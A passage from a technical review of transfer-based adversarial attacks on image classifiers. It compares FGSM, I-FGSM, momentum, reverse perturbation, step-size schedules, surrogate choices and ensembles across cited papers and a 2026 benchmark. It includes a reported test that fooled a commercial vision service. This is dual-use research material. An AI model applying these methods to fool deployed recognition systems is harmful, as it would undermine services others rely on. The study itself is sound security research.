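Early tests ran targeted attacks for only a few steps, such as the 20 allowed by Dong and colleagues. Qin, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *Boosting the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks with Reverse Adversarial Perturbation*, credit Zhao, Liu and Larson's *On Success and Simplicity* (2021) with showing that this was too few. With many more steps and a different loss, ordinary iterative attacks reached fairly high targeted transfer and did better than more elaborate attacks on a network's intermediate features.

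The different loss was the logit loss. With cross-entropy, a targeted attack can barely reduce its loss further once the surrogate gives the chosen class a probability near 1. At 0.99, for instance, the loss can fall by only about another 0.01. The logit loss uses the chosen class's raw score, which can keep rising even then, so later steps can still make progress.

Qin and colleagues' own results show that stopping an attack early can greatly understate how well it transfers. They used each of ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, VGG-16 and Inception v3 as the surrogate for attacks on the other three, giving 12 pairs, and ran each attack on 1,000 images with ε = 16 and α = 2. One attack combined momentum, random resizing and gradient smoothing that approximates averaging over slightly shifted copies of the image. With the logit loss, its average targeted success was 4.2% after ten steps, 20.0% after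 100, 23.2% after 300 and 22.9% after 400. From ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121, it rose from 16.3% after ten steps to 74.9% after 400. With cross-entropy instead of the logit loss, the average across all pairs after 400 steps was only 9.9%.

Targeted attacks unsurprisingly benefit from extra steps, since single-step attacks had hardly ever produced the class the attacker chose. For untargeted attacks, whether long runs help depends more on how the attack computes its gradients.

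### Looking for flat maxima

Qin and colleagues started from the idea that the target network's loss surface is a slightly distorted version of the surrogate's. An image on a sharp peak of the surrogate's loss may then miss the corresponding peak on the target, while an image on a flat maximum, where the loss stays high all around, should still have a high loss on the target.

Suppose the surrogate's loss is 10 at image A but drops to 2 nearby, while at image B it is 8 and never drops below 7 nearby. I-FGSM maximises only the loss at the image itself, so it favours A. If the target's loss surface is a slightly shifted copy of the surrogate's, the target's loss could be as low as 2 at A but would be at least 7 at B.

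To find images like B, Qin and colleagues replaced the loss at the image with the lowest loss in a region around it. For an untargeted attack, the problem becomes

$$\max_{x'}\ \min_{\|n\|_\infty \le \varepsilon_n} J(x'+n, y)$$

where x′ must stay within the budget ε of the clean image, and ε_n sets the size of the region. They call n the reverse adversarial perturbation because it works against the attack, pushing the image back toward a correct classification.

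Each step of the attack has two stages. The inner stage starts from n = 0 and moves downhill on the surrogate's loss several times:

$$n \leftarrow n - \alpha_n \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t + n, y))$$

The outer stage computes one more gradient at the weakened image and uses it to move the actual image uphill:

$$x_{t+1} = \mathrm{Clip}_{x,\varepsilon}\{x_t + \alpha \cdot \mathrm{sign}(\nabla J(x_t + n, y))\}$$

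The attack then discards n and starts the next step from the new image. A direction that raises the loss only at the top of a narrow peak contributes little to the update, because the inner stage moves off the peak before the attack measures the gradient.

For plain untargeted I-FGSM, Qin and colleagues set ε_n to 12 and the inner step to 2, so the inner stage takes six steps. For most other attacks, they set ε_n to 16. The region is therefore almost as wide as the whole budget, much like the noise that Wu and colleagues averaged over in 2018.

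The method works badly at the start of a run because the surrogate still classifies the image correctly, and the inner stage increases its confidence in the correct class. Qin and colleagues therefore added a late-start version, which runs the ordinary attack for 100 steps before switching on the reverse perturbation.

### From 10 steps to 400

The table gives the average untargeted success rate (%) over the 12 pairs after different numbers of steps. The step size was always 2.

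| Untargeted attack | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 45.0 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 57.6 |
| With momentum | 65.3 | 66.0 | 66.5 | 66.0 | 65.9 |
| With input diversity | 61.5 | 75.5 | 75.7 | 75.8 | 75.6 |
| With reverse perturbation | 23.9 | 62.0 | 65.9 | 66.4 | 66.9 |
| With reverse perturbation, late start | 45.1 | 57.3 | 65.1 | 67.1 | 67.6 |

Plain I-FGSM's success rose by an average of 12 points between 10 and 100 steps, with gains in all 12 pairs, including the three with a VGG surrogate. Average success then stayed level for another 300 steps, whereas a simple version of the overfitting conjecture predicts a decline.

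The fixed step size probably explains much of the early gain. With steps of size 2, a pixel can travel a total of 1.25 times the budget in ten steps and 12.5 times in a hundred. Qin and colleagues did not include FGSM, so their table does not show where a single step would rank, but Wu and colleagues' I-FGSM with 100 steps of size 1 had beaten FGSM in most pairs.

The late-start row is the most informative about later gradients. This attack and plain I-FGSM were identical for the first 100 steps, after which both had an average success of 57.3%. Over the next 100 steps, plain I-FGSM gained 0.2 points, while the late-start attack gained nearly 8. So later steps could still raise success considerably, but following the ordinary gradient at the current image barely did so.

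VGG surrogates were again an exception. The late-start attack's average success rate rose from 62.4% at 100 steps to 75.6% at 400 with the other three surrogates, but only from 41.7% to 43.5% with VGG-16. When Qin and colleagues combined the late start with momentum, results with VGG-16 improved too. Success against ResNet-50, for example, rose from 62.5% with momentum alone to 76.4% with both.

Targeted attacks with the logit loss showed a similar pattern at much lower rates.

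| Targeted attack | 10 | 100 | 200 | 300 | 400 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| I-FGSM | 0.4 | 1.7 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.3 |
| With momentum | 0.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| With input diversity | 2.4 | 15.0 | 16.7 | 16.7 | 16.6 |
| With reverse perturbation | 0.0 | 2.3 | 3.5 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| With reverse perturbation, late start | 0.4 | 1.7 | 5.4 | 5.7 | 5.5 |

Here plain I-FGSM did decline slightly after 100 steps. Its success rate when transferring from DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 rose from 1.8% at ten steps to 6.5% at 100, then fell to 5.0% at 400. The drop looks like overfitting, although 1.5 points on 1,000 images is a small change. Over the same 300 steps, the late-start attack's rate rose from 6.5% to 17.9%.

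Long runs did little for plain targeted attacks. The large gains that followed Zhao and colleagues' work came from combining long runs with random changes to the image. One such change, input diversity, raised the 100-step average from 1.7% to 15.0%, far more than any number of extra plain steps did.

### What the reverse perturbation costs, and what it adds

Attacks that run for the same number of steps can require different numbers of gradient computations. With six inner steps, 400 steps of the full attack take 2,800 gradients, compared with 2,200 for the late-start version and 400 for plain I-FGSM.

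In *SoK*, a review of 164 black-box attacks, Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023) object to the common practice of comparing transfer attacks at the same number of iterations, because an attacker usually cares about success within a given time. When they gave attacks equal time instead, some could run for more iterations and succeeded more often.

By that standard, the reverse perturbation still beats plain I-FGSM, whose results stopped improving long before 400 steps. It compares less well with input diversity, which needs only one gradient per step and reached 75.5% after 100 steps. Combining the two methods worked best, raising the 400-step average from 75.6% with input diversity alone to 86.4%.

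Qin and colleagues tested the method more fairly in a targeted experiment with ResNet-50 as the surrogate. They compared the reverse perturbation, which needed nine gradients per step here, with an attack that averaged the gradient over ten random resizings at every step. The two therefore took about the same amount of computation. Both built on the attack with momentum, smoothing and resizing described above.

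| Targeted success after 400 steps, % | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without either addition | 74.9 | 62.8 | 10.9 |
| Average over ten resizings | 76.9 | 66.9 | 11.2 |
| Reverse perturbation | 78.2 | 72.9 | 28.3 |
| Both | 86.1 | 79.5 | 32.8 |

Averaging added little, perhaps because the basic attack already resized the image at random over 400 steps. Using the worst nearby point helped more, especially on Inception v3. This suggests that the gain came from where the attack measured the gradient, not just from measuring more gradients.

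It is less clear whether flatness itself causes the better transfer. Qin and colleagues moved the finished adversarial images along 20 random directions and plotted how the surrogate's loss changed. It changed less for images made with the reverse perturbation, so the method does find flatter places. But a peak can be flat in most directions and steep in a few, so random directions are a weak test. The experiment also doesn't separate flatness from the other effects of moving the gradient.

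The gains also depended on the target. With four surrogates, the late-start version raised untargeted success on the ensemble-trained Inception ResNet v2 from 50.9% to 72.3%. On a ResNet-50 trained with multi-step adversarial training and an L∞ budget of 4, success rose only from 32.4% to 34.4%. On a network with built-in denoising layers, trained against perturbations of up to 16, it rose by 0.3 points. Raising the attack's budget to 20 increased that gain to 2.4 points, so the smaller budget may have been part of the problem.

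Google's commercial Cloud Vision service was less resistant. Qin and colleagues sent it 500 targeted images computed on ResNet-50 and counted a success if the target class, or one with a similar meaning, appeared among the ten labels it returned. A strong existing attack succeeded on 232 images, and adding the late-start reverse perturbation raised that to 342.

### The case for the first gradients

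Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023) took nearly the opposite view of later gradients in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Scheduled Step Size and Dual Example*. They ran I-FGSM on ResNet-18 with one to five steps, setting the step size α = ε/T as Dong and colleagues had. Two steps were enough to fool the surrogate every time. A single step transferred better than four or five steps to the five target models, which included two vision transformers (networks that process an image as a sequence of patches).

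They concluded that gradient directions near the clean image transfer better than those farther away. They argued that this happens because networks trained on the same photographs respond to similar features in ordinary images, but an adversarial image is unlike anything in the training data. The further an attack moves from the clean image, the more the networks' responses differ, and the less informative the surrogate's gradient is about the target.

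This suggests taking large steps first and small ones later. Zhang, Liu and colleagues tried four decreasing step-size schedules, each adding up to the same budget. Compared with equal steps, average transfer rose by 2.66 points with a logarithmic schedule, 2.75 with a linear one, 2.98 with a quadratic one and 2.72 with an exponential one. FGSM still did better than any of them.

In the exponential schedule, each step is about 37% of the one before, so the first takes up 63% of the budget, or 10.1 out of 16. All the later steps together can move a pixel by only 5.9, too little to reverse the first. FGSM uses this same first gradient, so the attack ends with FGSM's sign at nearly every pixel, but the size of the change can range from 4.2 to 16.

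It still transferred worse than FGSM. Because the signs were the same, the shortfall must come from the smaller changes, which arise wherever the surrogate's gradient flipped at a later step. So Zhang, Liu and colleagues' experiment is also consistent with I-FGSM transferring worse because its perturbation is shorter. It doesn't establish that the quality of the early directions is the cause.

### Two images instead of one

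Zhang, Liu and colleagues attributed the weak result to late steps that were too small to matter. They wanted an attack that took most of its gradients near the clean image but still moved the full distance. Their method separates these two jobs by keeping two images, a trial image x and an output image z, which both start as the clean image.

At step t, counting from 0, the attack computes the gradient gₜ at the trial image and updates three things:

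$$x_{t+1} = x_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(g_t)$$

$$m_{t+1} = \frac{t\,m_t + g_t}{t+1}$$

$$z_{t+1} = z_t + \alpha_t \cdot \mathrm{sign}(m_{t+1})$$

The trial image follows ordinary I-FGSM. The output image follows the sign of m, the equally weighted average of all gradients so far. The attack eventually uses the output image but never computes a gradient there.

The steps αₜ now grow instead of shrinking. With ten steps in the proportions 1, 2, 3, …, 10, the first step is 0.3 and the last is 2.9. After five steps the trial image has moved by at most 4.4 per pixel, compared with 8 for equal steps, so more of the gradients are computed close to the clean image. The largest steps of the output image come last, when the average already contains nearly all the gradients.

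This is close to momentum. An average has the same sign as the corresponding sum, so the output image moves much as it would under MI-FGSM with μ = 1. Unlike in MI-FGSM, the gradients come from a separate path, the steps grow, and the method does not rescale each gradient to the same total size before averaging.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues reported that the method raised I-FGSM's average success by 19.4 points to 92.5%. When they computed the attack on five networks and tested it on the sixth, I-FGSM gained 16.2 points, but MI-FGSM gained only 3.0. MI-FGSM already averages its gradients, so it had less to gain from a second way of averaging them, though at over 95% success it also had little room to improve.

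### Schedule or averaging?

Two of the same researchers returned to the idea a year later, and the two papers agree about the method. *Bag of Tricks to Boost Adversarial Transferability* (Zhang, Yao and Wang, 2024) calls its step-size schedule "increasing", but its formulas and plots show a decreasing one, and it explains that the first iterations get large steps. Only the second image gets increasing steps. The earlier paper has a similar slip in reverse, since its algorithm lists a decreasing sequence where the method needs an increasing one.

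They disagree somewhat about how much the schedule helps. Zhang, Yao and Wang computed attacks on VGG-16 for 10,000 images, with ten steps and ε = 16. The table gives the average success rate on the other networks, in percent. In the first column, the step size of an ordinary I-FGSM attack decreases. In the other two, the step size of the trial image increases, and the last column uses several trial images, each starting from different random noise.

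| Schedule | I-FGSM | One trial image | Several trial images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | 36.1 | 48.9 | 62.3 |
| Logarithmic | 35.9 | 50.6 | 62.9 |
| Linear | 35.7 | 40.9 | 62.0 |
| Exponential | 37.8 | 39.3 | 61.9 |
| Inverse power | 38.4 | 48.9 | 62.1 |

Using decreasing step sizes changed I-FGSM's result by between −0.4 and +2.3 points. With equal step sizes, adding one trial image gained almost 13 points, and using several gained another 13. With several trial images, the choice of step-size schedule changed the result by at most one point.

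Nearly all the benefit thus came from averaging gradients, and the steepest schedules were the worst choice for a single trial image. The 2023 results were similar, with logarithmic steps doing best and exponential steps worst. This weakens the argument that gradients help more the closer they are to the clean image. If closeness mattered most, the exponential schedule should have done well, because it keeps the trial image near the clean one for longest.

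### Collecting gradients before the attack

Guo, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Transferability with Neighbourhood Gradient Information*, used early gradients differently. Their attack takes a few steps, then restarts from the clean image but keeps its momentum, a running sum of the gradients it found near that image. They call these gradients "neighbourhood gradient information" and the restart "example backtracking".

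In a preliminary test on Inception v3, they added extra rounds of this kind before a normal attack. One round improved transfer markedly. The gain was large by five rounds and then levelled off, which they took as a sign that gradients from farther away contribute less. But averaging has diminishing returns, so the curve would have the same shape even if all the gradients were equally good.

The extra rounds take computation, so to keep the total number of gradients fixed, the attack must cross the budget in fewer, larger steps. Guo and colleagues found that doubling the step size alone slightly improved success on ordinary targets but reduced it by 5.2 to 9.3 points on adversarially trained ones. Wu and colleagues' finding that large steps help thus did not extend to these defended networks. To address this, Guo and colleagues computed gradients on both the original image and a partly masked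 copy, so that the attack could not rely only on the regions that matter most to the surrogate.

Zhang, Yao and Wang compared two ways of collecting momentum before an attack begins, which bears on whether closeness or variety makes these gradients useful. One ran MI-FGSM for five iterations, and the other computed gradients at five random points within the budget. The figures are average success rates in percent after the usual ten steps.

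| Attack | No initial momentum | Five attack iterations | Five random points |
|---|---|---|---|
| MI-FGSM | 55.6 | 60.7 | 64.4 |
| Variance tuning | 69.5 | 70.6 | 78.1 |

The random points could lie anywhere within the budget, so they were not especially close to the clean image, but they still did better than points along the attack's own path. A run of attack steps moves in one direction and repeatedly meets the same features of the surrogate, while random points surround the image on all sides. The first gradients may be useful mainly because they are taken before the attack has settled on one peak of the surrogate's loss.

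### Can both findings hold?

Differences in step size explain part of the conflict. Both Zhang teams set the step size α to ε/T, so adding steps did not let a pixel move any farther. Qin and colleagues kept the step size fixed, so adding steps did let a pixel move farther. With more steps, I-FGSM transferred worse in the Zhang teams' experiments and better in Qin and colleagues', even when the surrogate was VGG-16 in both.

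This doesn't explain why some attacks gain from extra steps under the same step-size rule that harms I-FGSM. Zhang, Yao and Wang varied the number of steps T from 1 to 20 for several attacks on the same surrogate, with step size α = ε/T throughout. I-FGSM transferred less well as T rose. Variance tuning, which corrects each gradient using the average gradient at 20 nearby points, kept improving up to 20 steps. Most of the momentum-based attacks had results between these two and improved at first.

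That fits the idea that later gradients help only after the attack has removed some of what is specific to the surrogate. Variance tuning removes some of it by averaging over nearby points, which plain I-FGSM doesn't do. The late-start experiment supports the idea more directly, because its two versions shared their first 100 steps and differed only in how they computed gradients afterwards. Xie and colleagues had also found that extra steps helped an attack with input diversity at a fixed step size.

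This explanation does not fully account for momentum, which also averages gradients but gained less than a point between 10 and 400 steps in Qin and colleagues' experiment. The gradients in momentum's running sum all come from one path, so averaging them would not remove a feature of the surrogate that persists along that path. Random points and random resizing vary the gradients in ways that the path does not.

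It is also unclear how far from the clean image the reverse perturbation ends up. After a long run, many pixels are probably near the edge of the budget, 16 away from their original values. The inner stage then moves each pixel by up to 12 in the direction that makes the surrogate more likely to classify the image correctly, which may often be back toward the clean image. A pixel at +16 could be at +4 when the attack measures its gradient. If this is typical, the most successful long runs also take their gradients fairly close to the clean image, and the results would be consistent with Zhang, Liu and colleagues' view after all.

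Measuring those distances would help settle the matter, as would a test that included FGSM and varied the number of steps and the step size separately. The test would also compare gradients computed near the clean image with those computed far from it, after averaging each over the same number of random points. If the far gradients transferred as well as the near ones, I-FGSM's weakness would come from following unaveraged gradients rather than from moving far from the clean image.

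## 2020 to 2026: choosing the surrogate and comparing attacks under common conditions

If multi-step attacks overfit the surrogate, an attacker can change the surrogate instead of the attack. A network with fewer peculiarities should give the attack less to overfit. Since 2020, researchers have tried networks that were stopped early in training, had flatter losses, or were trained to resist attacks, as well as large pools of networks. Their main experiments used multi-step attacks, so they show which surrogates help those attacks but not whether FGSM would have gained as much. Wu and colleagues had already found that FGSM also transfers better from simpler networks.

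### Stopping the surrogate's training early

In 2020 and 2021, papers by Benz, Zhang, Nitin and others reported that attacks transfer better from a half-trained surrogate than from a fully trained one. They distinguished robust features, which still indicate the right class after a small adversarial perturbation, from non-robust features, which also help on clean images but stop working under attack. In their account, a network learns mostly robust features first and non-robust ones later, and attacks on the earlier, more stable features transfer better.

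Gubri, Cordy and Le Traon (2023), in *Going Further*, confirmed the effect but disputed the explanation. They attacked a ResNet-50 with I-FGSM after every training epoch and tested the resulting images on ten fully trained networks. Transfer usually peaked between one-third and two-thirds of the way through training and then fell, except against two vision transformers on ImageNet, where it levelled off.

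Gubri and colleagues then trained surrogates on two altered versions of CIFAR-10, one containing mostly robust features and the other mostly non-robust ones. Transfer from both surrogates peaked between epochs 50 and 100 and then fell. Under the explanation being tested, transfer should have fallen throughout training for the first surrogate and risen for the second. They also tested an ordinary surrogate against targets trained on one kind of feature, and the same stage of the surrogate's training worked best against both kinds of target.

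Transfer peaked just after each cut in the learning rate, which sets how far each training update moves the weights. The standard schedule divided the rate by ten at epochs 50 and 100. When Gubri and colleagues instead made a single cut at another epoch, the peak moved with it, and there was no peak when they kept the rate constant.

### Flatter losses

The same cuts also made the loss less sharp, meaning that it rose less steeply when the network's weights, rather than the image's pixels, changed slightly. Gubri and colleagues suggest that a cut lets training settle into a broad valley of the loss, where transfer is best, and that further training leads into narrow holes, where the learned features are too specific to one network.

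If that is right, training that avoids sharp places should produce better surrogates than stopping early does. Gubri and colleagues tried this with sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM), an existing training method that takes two steps per update. Leaving out a standard penalty on large weights, they are

$$u_t = \rho\,\frac{\nabla L(w_t)}{\|\nabla L(w_t)\|_2}, \qquad w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\nabla L(w_t + u_t)$$

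Here w stands for the weights, L for the training loss and η for the learning rate. The first step moves the weights a distance ρ in the direction that raises the loss most. The second step computes the gradient at that higher-loss point and uses it to update the original weights. Qin and colleagues' reverse perturbation applies much the same procedure to an image's pixels, with the signs reversed.

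Engineers usually set ρ to about 0.05, but 0.3 gave the best transfer. The table shows the average success rate (%) on ten targets, with a ResNet-50 surrogate and a budget of ε = 4. It also shows training compute relative to ordinary full training.

| Surrogate's training | ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | Cost, ImageNet / CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, full length | 17.8 | 56.1 | 1 / 1 |
| Ordinary, stopped early | 20.0 | 70.2 | 0.77 / 0.36 |
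| Adversarial, with tiny perturbations | 49.7 | 62.5 | 4 / 8 |
| SAM with ρ = 0.3 | 48.8 | 85.5 | 2 / 2 |

On ImageNet, SAM beat early stopping by 28.8 points. Early stopping gained only 2 points there, compared with 14 on CIFAR-10, so the evidence for early stopping comes mostly from small images.

Better classification does not explain the gain. A ResNet-18 trained on ImageNet with the larger ρ classified 67.9% of clean images correctly, compared with 69.8% after ordinary training. A stronger penalty on large weights reduced transfer, so not every constraint on training helped.

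This is good evidence that part of I-FGSM's weakness comes from the surrogate, because the attack's success on ImageNet nearly tripled when only the surrogate changed. But momentum still raised success on the flatter SAM surrogate from 48.8% to 59.6%, a gain of 11 points compared with 9 on the ordinary one. This suggests that SAM does not remove everything that momentum corrects. The reverse perturbation also raised success on the SAM surrogate, to 56.2%.

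### Surrogates trained to resist attacks

The row for adversarial training with tiny perturbations also suggests that a network trained to ignore small, arbitrary changes to an image may have fewer peculiarities for an attack to exploit. Two recent studies seem to reach different conclusions about whether such networks make better surrogates.

Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa (2025), in *Defense That Attacks*, found that attacks transfer better from adversarially trained surrogates than from ordinary ones. They adversarially trained 36 ImageNet architectures with a small budget of ε = 2. For the transfer test, they used four small networks as surrogates and eight larger ones as targets, each in an ordinary and an adversarially trained version. They attacked 2,000 images at ε = 16 with a momentum attack that averages the gradient over 20 copies of each image, ranging from nearly black to full brightness.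 The table gives average target accuracy, so lower numbers mean better transfer.

| Surrogate | Ordinary targets | Adversarially trained targets |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 32.9% | 48.1% |
| Adversarially trained | 26.6% | 13.2% |

Awad and colleagues attribute this to what the networks learn. In a picture of an ostrich, the adversarially trained DenseNet-121 relied on the head, body and legs, while the ordinary version relied on feather texture and patches of background. Different networks are more likely to share features like the body parts. Attacks made on some ordinary surrogates also transferred well to larger networks from the same family, such as from DenseNet-121 to DenseNet-201, whose features looked much alike.

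The 13.2% is less dramatic than it looks, partly because the adversarially trained networks mostly classified only 57% to 69% of clean images correctly and would have made many of the errors without an attack. They also had little resistance to large perturbations. Ordinary white-box PGD with a budget of only 5 typically reduced their accuracy to about 10%, so a transferred attack with a budget of 16 could fool them without being especially effective.

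In *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning*, Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum (2026) tested nine attacks on 181 networks and found no clear relation between a surrogate's robustness and transfer. They ranked defended CIFAR-10 networks by accuracy under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong white-box attacks, and took one surrogate from each tenth of the ranking. They used each surrogate to attack the other defended networks at ε = 8. The correlation between the surrogate's robustness and transfer ranged from −0.5 to 0.5 across the attacks.

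These results are compatible. Awad and colleagues compared adversarially trained surrogates with ordinary ones, whereas all ten surrogates in the correlation test were defended. Making an ordinary surrogate robust could change it a great deal, even if making it more robust after that changes it little. Ten surrogates are also too few to rule out a moderate relation, since with so few a correlation must exceed about 0.63 in size to be statistically significant.

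Fenaux and colleagues also compared ordinary and defended surrogates. Their results against defended targets agree with those of Awad and colleagues. On CIFAR-10, attacks on these targets added 2.5 points of error on average with ordinary surrogates and between 7 and 9 with defended ones. But against ordinary targets, defended surrogates did much worse than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, average error was 57.4% with ordinary surrogates and at most 32.4% with defended ones, not far above the targets' 24.2% error without an attack.

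This conflicts with the first column of Awad and colleagues' table, probably in large part because the perturbation budgets differ. Fenaux and colleagues attacked ImageNet at ε = 4, a quarter of Awad and colleagues' budget. They took their defended surrogates from RobustBench, a public collection of networks that withstand perturbations of about that size. In *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses*, PGD at ε = 4 fooled a ResNet-50 from the same collection on only 32.2% of images even with white-box access, and the resulting images fooled an ordinary ResNet-50 on 5.6%. At ε = 16, plain PGD images computed on a robust Swin-B, a type of vision transformer, fooled ordinary networks 78.5% of the time.

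The strength of the surrogate's adversarial training also matters. The surrogate in Gubri and colleagues' table had learned to resist only tiny perturbations, and it worked well against ordinary targets even at ε = 4. This fits the earlier finding in *Why Does Little Robustness Help?* that adversarial training with a small budget smooths a surrogate without changing its gradients too much. A result from Fenaux and colleagues also supports this. One of the nine attacks they tested, LGV, first trains the surrogate further at a high learning rate, which they think weakens its defence. With the most robust CIFAR-10 surrogate, LGV caused 95.5% error on ordinary targets, while none of the other eight attacks exceeded 33%.

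### When plain attacks catch up

Robust surrogates also allow a more direct test of the overfitting conjecture. If elaborate attacks transfer better because they avoid overfitting to the surrogate's peculiarities, their lead over a plain attack should shrink on a surrogate with few peculiarities.

*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* compares PGD at ε = 4 with OPS, an attack that computes gradients through many random transformations and random perturbations of the image. When the surrogate was an ordinary ResNet-50, OPS images fooled three other ordinary networks 14.3% of the time on average, compared with 2.8% for PGD. When four adversarially trained networks each served as the surrogate for attacks on the others, OPS averaged 5.9% and PGD 5.8%.

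The lead disappeared, as the conjecture predicts. But OPS was also much weaker than PGD on the robust surrogates themselves, fooling the ResNet-50 on 13.4% of images compared with PGD's 32.2%. Its weaker optimisation may have offset some of its gain from better transfer. The targets also differed between the two tests.

These comparisons do not include FGSM, so they do not show whether the gap between single-step and multi-step attacks narrows on robust surrogates. There is reason to expect that it would, because adversarial training tends to make the loss smoother near the image. On a smoother loss, later gradients are more similar to the first, so the two attacks should produce more similar perturbations.

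### Why several surrogates help

An attacker can also average the gradients of several networks. This shrinks the part of each gradient that is specific to its network, much as Wu and colleagues' averaging over noisy copies of an image did. If these parts are independent, averaging four networks halves their size, and averaging 20 reduces it to about 22% of the original.

Averaging over noisy copies of the input removes only what varies between nearby points, so any peculiarity the surrogate has throughout the neighbourhood remains. Averaging over networks can remove that too, provided the networks differ.

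Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Use as Many Surrogates as You Want*, asked whether an attack must use every surrogate at every step. Their selective ensemble attack draws a random subset of surrogates at each step, averages their logits and computes one gradient from the result. In the training analogy, this resembles ordinary network training, which computes each update from a small random batch of data.

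The experiments used ten-step MI-FGSM at ε = 16 on 1,000 images that every network classified correctly. The pool contained 20 ordinary networks, and the eight targets were two convolutional networks, two vision transformers and four defences.

| Surrogates used at each step | Average success | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|
| The same 4 | 72.6% | 1 |
| 4 drawn from 20 | 88.4% | 1 |
| All 20 | 93.2% | 5 |

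Drawing a new set of four surrogates each time gained nearly 16 points for the same computation, and came within 5 points of using all 20. In a smaller test on the four defences, three fixed surrogates averaged 30.8%, compared with 35.1% for drawing three out of four at each step and 35.2% for using all four. The fourth network was almost as useful when it was used in only some of the steps as when it was used in all of them.

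In the most telling test, the attack drew two of the 20 networks at each step, without repeats. Over ten steps it used each network exactly once, so it never returned to one to refine its fit. Its average success rate was 85.5%, well above that of the attack on four fixed surrogates, with half as many networks per step.

But the best result in the table came from using all 20 networks ten times each, so repetition isn't harmful in itself. The harm seems to come from reusing the same few networks.

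Variety among the surrogates also helps. Yang and colleagues compared four networks from one family with four from different families. The average success rate against the vision transformers and the defences was 55% with four VGGs, 66% to 70% with four networks from any one of three other families, and 72% with the mixed set. The VGGs were again the worst surrogates, perhaps because the whole family shares peculiarities that averaging over four networks barely reduces.

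The best evidence of how using several surrogates affects the single-step advantage is still Dong and colleagues' 2017 experiment, in which I-FGSM overtook FGSM on ordinary targets once both attacks used three surrogates.

### The 2026 benchmark

Researchers who propose new attacks tend to choose their own networks, images and attacks for comparison. In their 2026 benchmark, Wang and colleagues ran more than a hundred attacks under the same conditions, mostly with a single ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate. The table averages their results over three kinds of target, excluding the surrogate. The figures are unfiltered error rates in percent.

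| Attack | Convolutional networks (3) | Vision transformers (4) | Defences (5) | All 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 45.2 | 16.0 | 28.9 | 28.7 |
| I-FGSM | 29.3 | 12.3 | 24.6 | 21.7 |
| MI-FGSM | 49.6 | 22.8 | 31.5 | 33.1 |
| MEF | 93.6 | 81.6 | 60.3 | 75.7 |
| OPS | 98.7 | 94.8 | 82.0 | 90.4 |

MEF was the strongest of the benchmark's attacks that change only how the gradient is computed. Like Qin and colleagues' attack, it looks for flat maxima by considering the worst points near the image. OPS was the strongest of the attacks that transform the input.

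FGSM's lead over I-FGSM was widest on convolutional networks, at 16 points. It was under 4 points on vision transformers, where both attacks mostly failed. The lead looks smaller in the benchmark's overall averages, 30.3% for FGSM and 27.7% for I-FGSM, because they include the ResNet-50 used to compute both attacks. I-FGSM fooled that network almost every time and FGSM only half the time. Excluding that network widens FGSM's overall lead to 7 points.

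Some of the figures for defended networks are a poor measure of the attacks. Against an adversarially trained network, FGSM, I-FGSM and MI-FGSM scored 40.0%, 39.7% and 40.6%. Against randomised smoothing, a defence that classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes a vote, they scored between 26.2% and 27.4%. Since three such different attacks scored almost the same, the networks would probably make most of these errors on unmodified images too.

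FGSM still beat MI-FGSM on only one of the 12 targets, DiffPure, which adds noise to an image and then removes it with an image-generating network. This is meant to remove the perturbation too. FGSM reached 15.8% on DiffPure, MI-FGSM 13.3% and I-FGSM 8.7%. FGSM also beat nine other multi-step attacks out of the 26 in the same group. This fits the 2016 experiments, where FGSM's perturbations best survived blur and noise. But some multi-step attacks did much better than FGSM on DiffPure, with MEF reaching 44.3% and OPS 88.9%.

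Both plain attacks trail current methods by a wide margin, more than 60 points in the case of OPS. Part of that margin comes from extra computation, because every attack in the table except FGSM made ten updates, but the best ones combine many gradients in each update. Wang and colleagues point out that several newer attacks failed to beat variance tuning with momentum, a method from 2021, and they blame unfair comparisons in the original papers.

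The benchmark also includes an attack based on the idea that a perturbation transfers worse when its parts raise the surrogate's loss mainly in combination. This attack, which adds a penalty on such interactions to MI-FGSM, scored 59.4% on VGG-16 and 14.8% on a vision transformer, compared with 57.9% and 14.5% for MI-FGSM alone. Penalising interactions barely improved transfer here, so this test gives the idea little support.

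### Smaller budgets and harder goals

All the benchmark's results allow a change of 16 per pixel. To keep such large distortions from overstating transfer, *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* proposes four stricter conditions:

- a budget of ε = 4 for untargeted attacks, which is its main test;
- targeted attacks at ε = 16, since general damage rarely produces one chosen class;
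- pairs of networks with the same architecture, only one of them adversarially trained;
- only images that every network in the comparison classifies correctly beforehand.

The researchers tested seven attacks under the first two conditions, using 500 images, an ordinary ResNet-50 as the surrogate and three newer networks as targets. The table gives the average success rates, in percent, for four of the attacks. BFA distorts the features in the surrogate's intermediate layers.

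| Attack | Untargeted, ε = 16 | Untargeted, ε = 4 | Targeted, ε = 16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.0 |
| BFA | 51.4 | 6.9 | 0.6 |
| MEF | 49.4 | 8.6 | 1.6 |
| OPS | 71.9 | 14.3 | 11.7 |

The gains of BFA and MEF over PGD depended most on a large perturbation budget. They led PGD by more than 40 points at ε = 16 but by only 4 to 6 at ε = 4, where neither could reliably produce a chosen class. OPS kept more of its advantage. At ε = 4 it had five times PGD's success rate and a modest ability to produce a chosen class.

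That doesn't prove that distortion caused the larger gains. A perturbation that exploits a shared weakness is also less effective at a quarter of the size. If the target's loss were linear, it would rise by a quarter as much. PGD's result at ε = 16 suggests that distortion alone is not enough, since its images had the same pixel limit and fooled the targets only 6.2% of the time. However, PGD's perturbations are probably shorter in L2 norm than those of the other attacks, which confounds the comparison. Random noise of the same L2 norm and texture would be a better control.

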